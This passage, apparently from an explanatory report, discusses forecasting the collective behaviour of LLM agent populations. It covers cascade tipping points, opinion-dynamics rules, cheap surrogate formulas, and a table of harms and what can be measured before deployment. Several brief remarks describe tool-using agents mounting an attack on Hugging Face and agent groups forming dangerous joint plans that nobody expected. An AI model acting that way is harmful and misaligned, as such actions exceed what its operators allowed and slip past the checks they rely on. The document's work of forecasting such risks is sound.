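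As in the Reed-Frost model, a few sharers can start a large cascade only if each persuades more than one other agent on average. If every agent has three contacts, a new sharer usually got the post from one of them and has two left to persuade. Agents shared a post supporting gun ownership 82 per cent of the time when one of three contacts had shared it, so each new sharer would persuade 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 others. For the other three posts, on migration and the police, each would persuade at most 2 × 0.23 = 0.46. As expected, only the gun post had a sudden jump on a sparse random network, where agents had two contacts on average. It started with about 1.6 per cent of agents and reached 73 per cent.

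Agents' responses depended on the number of contacts who had shared a post as well as the fraction. Agents shared at most 1 per cent of the time when 2 out of 10 contacts had shared, but between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 out of 100 had. Using the full table of responses, mean-field theory closely matched the outcomes, including the tipping points, of cascades in which the language model made every decision. When Baumann and Starnini averaged over the number of contacts, so that only the fraction mattered, the predicted final share on the most unequal network changed by 17 to 38 percentage points on average.

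Part of that error comes from a crude average of the responses, which gave 94 per cent of the weight to the 11 per cent of agents with ten or more contacts. Weighting the responses in more natural ways still left an error of at least 2.9 points for every post and network.

The full table's success is also not very surprising. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and the two numbers, so an accurate table had to reproduce their decisions. The experiment is better evidence about what forecasters must measure than about how predictable more complicated agents are.

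Measuring the table took about two million queries per post. Simulating a full cascade among 1,000 agents with six contacts each takes at most about 6,000, so simulation would need far fewer queries for a single cascade. The table saves work when forecasters want to try many networks or when the population is very large. A single cascade among a million agents could take six million queries, while the table would still take about two million, as long as no agent had more contacts than the table covers.

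### Predicting changes of opinion

Unlike sharing a post, which agents cannot undo, opinions can change in both directions. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) simulated 9,600 communities of 32 agents, using four fairly small models. The agents either chose between two answers to a maths question or said whether they agreed with a political statement. Over eight rounds, they exchanged short messages with neighbours labelled friendly or unfriendly in the prompt.

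El and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the agents' decisions. Let *S*₊ be the number of friendly neighbours who agree with a statement minus the number who disagree, and *S*₋ the same for unfriendly neighbours. The probability that an agent agrees in the next round is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*h*)), with *h* = *g* + *b*₊*S*₊ + *b*₋*S*₋.

Here *g* is the agent's own leaning, and *b*₊ and *b*₋ are the weights it gives to friendly and unfriendly neighbours. Friendly neighbours always had the larger weight. In six of the eight combinations of model and question type, even unfriendly neighbours pulled agents slightly towards their own opinion, which helps explain why communities tended towards consensus. This was useful in maths, where more majorities switched to the correct answer than away from it. On political statements, three of the four models drifted towards the political right.

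Most agents keep their opinion from one round to the next, so a forecast of no change is usually correct but not very informative. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to changes and non-changes, and to each of the two opinions. On this measure, the no-change forecast scores 50 per cent for a single step, and their rule scored 75 to 86 per cent. In rollouts, where the rule started from the first opinions and then used its own predictions, it scored 61 to 77 per cent. Assuming that everyone would keep their first opinion scored 53 to 65 per cent on the same test, so the rule's advantage was much smaller.

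Predictions of the mix of outcomes were better. El and colleagues sorted communities into five types, such as those where the first majority lasted and those where it switched sides. On average, the predicted share of each type was wrong by about 3 percentage points for maths and 5 for politics, and the largest error was about 10. But when they ran a community four times with the same agents, network and question, the runs often ended up as different types, so no forecast based only on the set-up could have reliably predicted what a single community would do.

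The rule also applies to larger models. In a community of 64 agents, half running on GPT-5.6-sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it scored 80 to 82 per cent for one step and 67 to 70 per cent in rollouts.

### Good predictions of individuals, bad predictions of groups

A model that predicts individuals well can still predict the group badly. Suppose half of 100 agents will agree with a statement. A model that gives every agent a 50 per cent chance of agreeing doesn't distinguish between them, but its expected total of 50 is exactly right. Another model gives a 95 per cent chance to the agents who will agree and 25 per cent to those who won't. Its predictions for individuals are much better, but its expected total is 60.

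Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, looked for this problem in 9,455 of El and colleagues' communities. Knowing the neighbours' opinions improved one-step predictions for every model and type of question. On new questions, it also improved group forecasts of the share of agents who agreed, but only by about 1.6 percentage points. Adding opinions from earlier rounds improved one-step predictions in 15 of 16 settings but did not clearly improve group forecasts.

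Some errors were large. For Qwen on maths questions, the forecast share was wrong by about 25 points on average. For Llama on political statements, when both the questions and the networks were new, a rule that used neighbours' opinions was wrong by about 27 points. A rule that ignored neighbours was wrong by only 9, although it was worse at predicting individuals. Itkin's rules left out some information that El and colleagues used, so these figures do not show that the original model was equally inaccurate.

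Itkin then ran new communities on 24 new statements and gave the forecasters the results of the first three rounds. One simple model used only two probabilities from those rounds, that an agent who agreed would keep agreeing and that one who disagreed would change sides. For Qwen, this model's mean squared error over the next three rounds was less than a tenth of that of a network-based model adjusted to the same rounds. For Gemma, neither model was reliably better. This is some evidence that a short trial can help more than a detailed model, at least for forecasting the next few rounds.

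### Cheap substitutes for agents

Forecasters who can't afford to run a language model for every agent can replace each model with a simple formula. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) did this for eight published simulations. Each formula had 2 to 12 parameters, which Itkin fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand answers from a language model. The simulations then ran on a laptop.

How well a single average agent can represent a population depends mainly on what the agents see. If they all react to the same figure, such as the inflation rate, the average agent works, and its error falls in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. If they see different things, the error may stop falling. Suppose half of them see that 20 per cent of their contacts use an app and the other half see 60 per cent, and each installs it with a probability equal to the square of that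 share. On average, (4 + 36)/2 = 20 per cent install it. An average agent that sees 40 per cent installs it with a probability of 16 per cent, which is 4 percentage points too low however many agents there are.

Itkin calculated from the fitted formulas that when each household in a simulated economy saw its own slightly wrong figure, the forecast of how many would work stopped improving above about 29 households. The forecast of their spending kept improving up to about 25,000 households, because spending responded almost linearly to the figure.

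Small errors can also build up. Suppose each round adds an error of 1 percentage point, and the model multiplies any existing error by *L*. The total error after *T* rounds is then at most 1 + *L* + *L*² + … + *L*^(*T*−1) points. With *L* = 0.8, it never exceeds 5 points. With *L* = 1.2, it can reach 16.5 after eight rounds. A population near a tipping point tends to magnify differences like this, so a formula that predicts one round well may be useless for predicting ten.

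One of Itkin's checks is useful for any forecast. The simulated economy had reproduced Okun's law, a relationship between unemployment and economic output. Itkin found that the law also appeared when the households' decisions contained no behaviour worth modelling, because the simulation's accounting guaranteed it. Reproducing the law was therefore no evidence that the agents behaved realistically.

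### What carries over to deployed agents

The numbers in these studies apply to particular models, prompts and tasks, and several of the models are old. The method should carry over to other settings better than the numbers do, but deployed agents have features that make the response table harder to measure.

Memory is the most obvious obstacle to forecasting. In the naming game, each extra conversation that agents remember makes the table of responses to possible memories about four times as long. If agents remembered ten conversations instead of five, the table would cover about 1.4 million possible memories. An agent that works from a long transcript has far too many possible histories to list, so forecasters must guess which parts of the history matter. Baumann and Starnini suggest testing the guess by comparing the forecast with a full simulation and adding detail until the two agree.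 Agents with different goals or instructions need separate tables, and so do different models.

Giving agents tools creates a deeper problem, because a response table covers only the actions that researchers thought to include. Agents choose between two words in the naming game and between yes and no in the cascade experiment, but an agent that can write and run code has too many possible actions to list. Nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face from a table that did not include it.

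Deployed agents may also choose their own contacts. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, 100 agents decided how much to communicate with one another while they answered questions or debated. A mean-field equation predicted how the network would develop. In some set-ups the weaker models became the most central, and false information then spread more. The experiment made prominent agents easier to meet, so some of their advantage came from the design. But it shows that forecasters may be able to predict changes in a network as well as behaviour on it.

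After a model update, a few hundred queries would be enough to check whether the most important entries in the table have changed.

### Which harms can be forecast

How far these problems matter depends on the harm and on what someone wants to know about it.

| Harm | Prediction target | Measure before deployment | Find out in a trial population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased convention | Regime: which convention wins | Responses to different histories, then the result at the planned size and on the planned network | Whether the convention affects decisions about people |
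| Runaway cascade | Tipping point | Responses for each number of contacts and sharers | Whether memory or the content of messages changes the responses |
| Herding towards a wrong answer | Distribution of outcomes | How strongly right and wrong neighbours influence an agent | How often the same set-up ends badly |
| Overuse of a shared service | Bound on the total cost | The cost of each combination of choices | The agents' regret, which the bound requires |
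| Joint plan that nobody expected | Exact trajectory | Which tools and channels the agents can reach | Whether agents make such plans at all |

Winning conventions and tipping points, the first two rows, are the most promising to forecast because calculations from single-agent measurements have predicted both. Herding is harder, since El and colleagues could predict the mix of outcomes across communities but not the outcome in each one. No useful calculation currently exists for an unexpected joint plan.

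Before deployment, developers should take the measurements with the same instructions, tools and message format that the agents will use. They should also vary the wording of the prompt, because a result that changes with the wording is unreliable. If the agents will see forecasts of their own behaviour, they must also see them during the measurements. If the calculation puts the population close to a tipping point, developers can change the design instead of trying to make the forecast more precise. For instance, they could limit the number of contacts or stop showing agents how many others have shared something.

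A trial population should be close to the planned size, since some biases appear only in larger groups, and it should run long enough for memories and contacts to develop. Forecasters also need many separate runs, because each run shows only one possible outcome. Even then, trials can easily miss rare events. If agents form a dangerous plan in one run out of a hundred, there is about a three in four chance that the plan will not appear in any of 30 trial runs.
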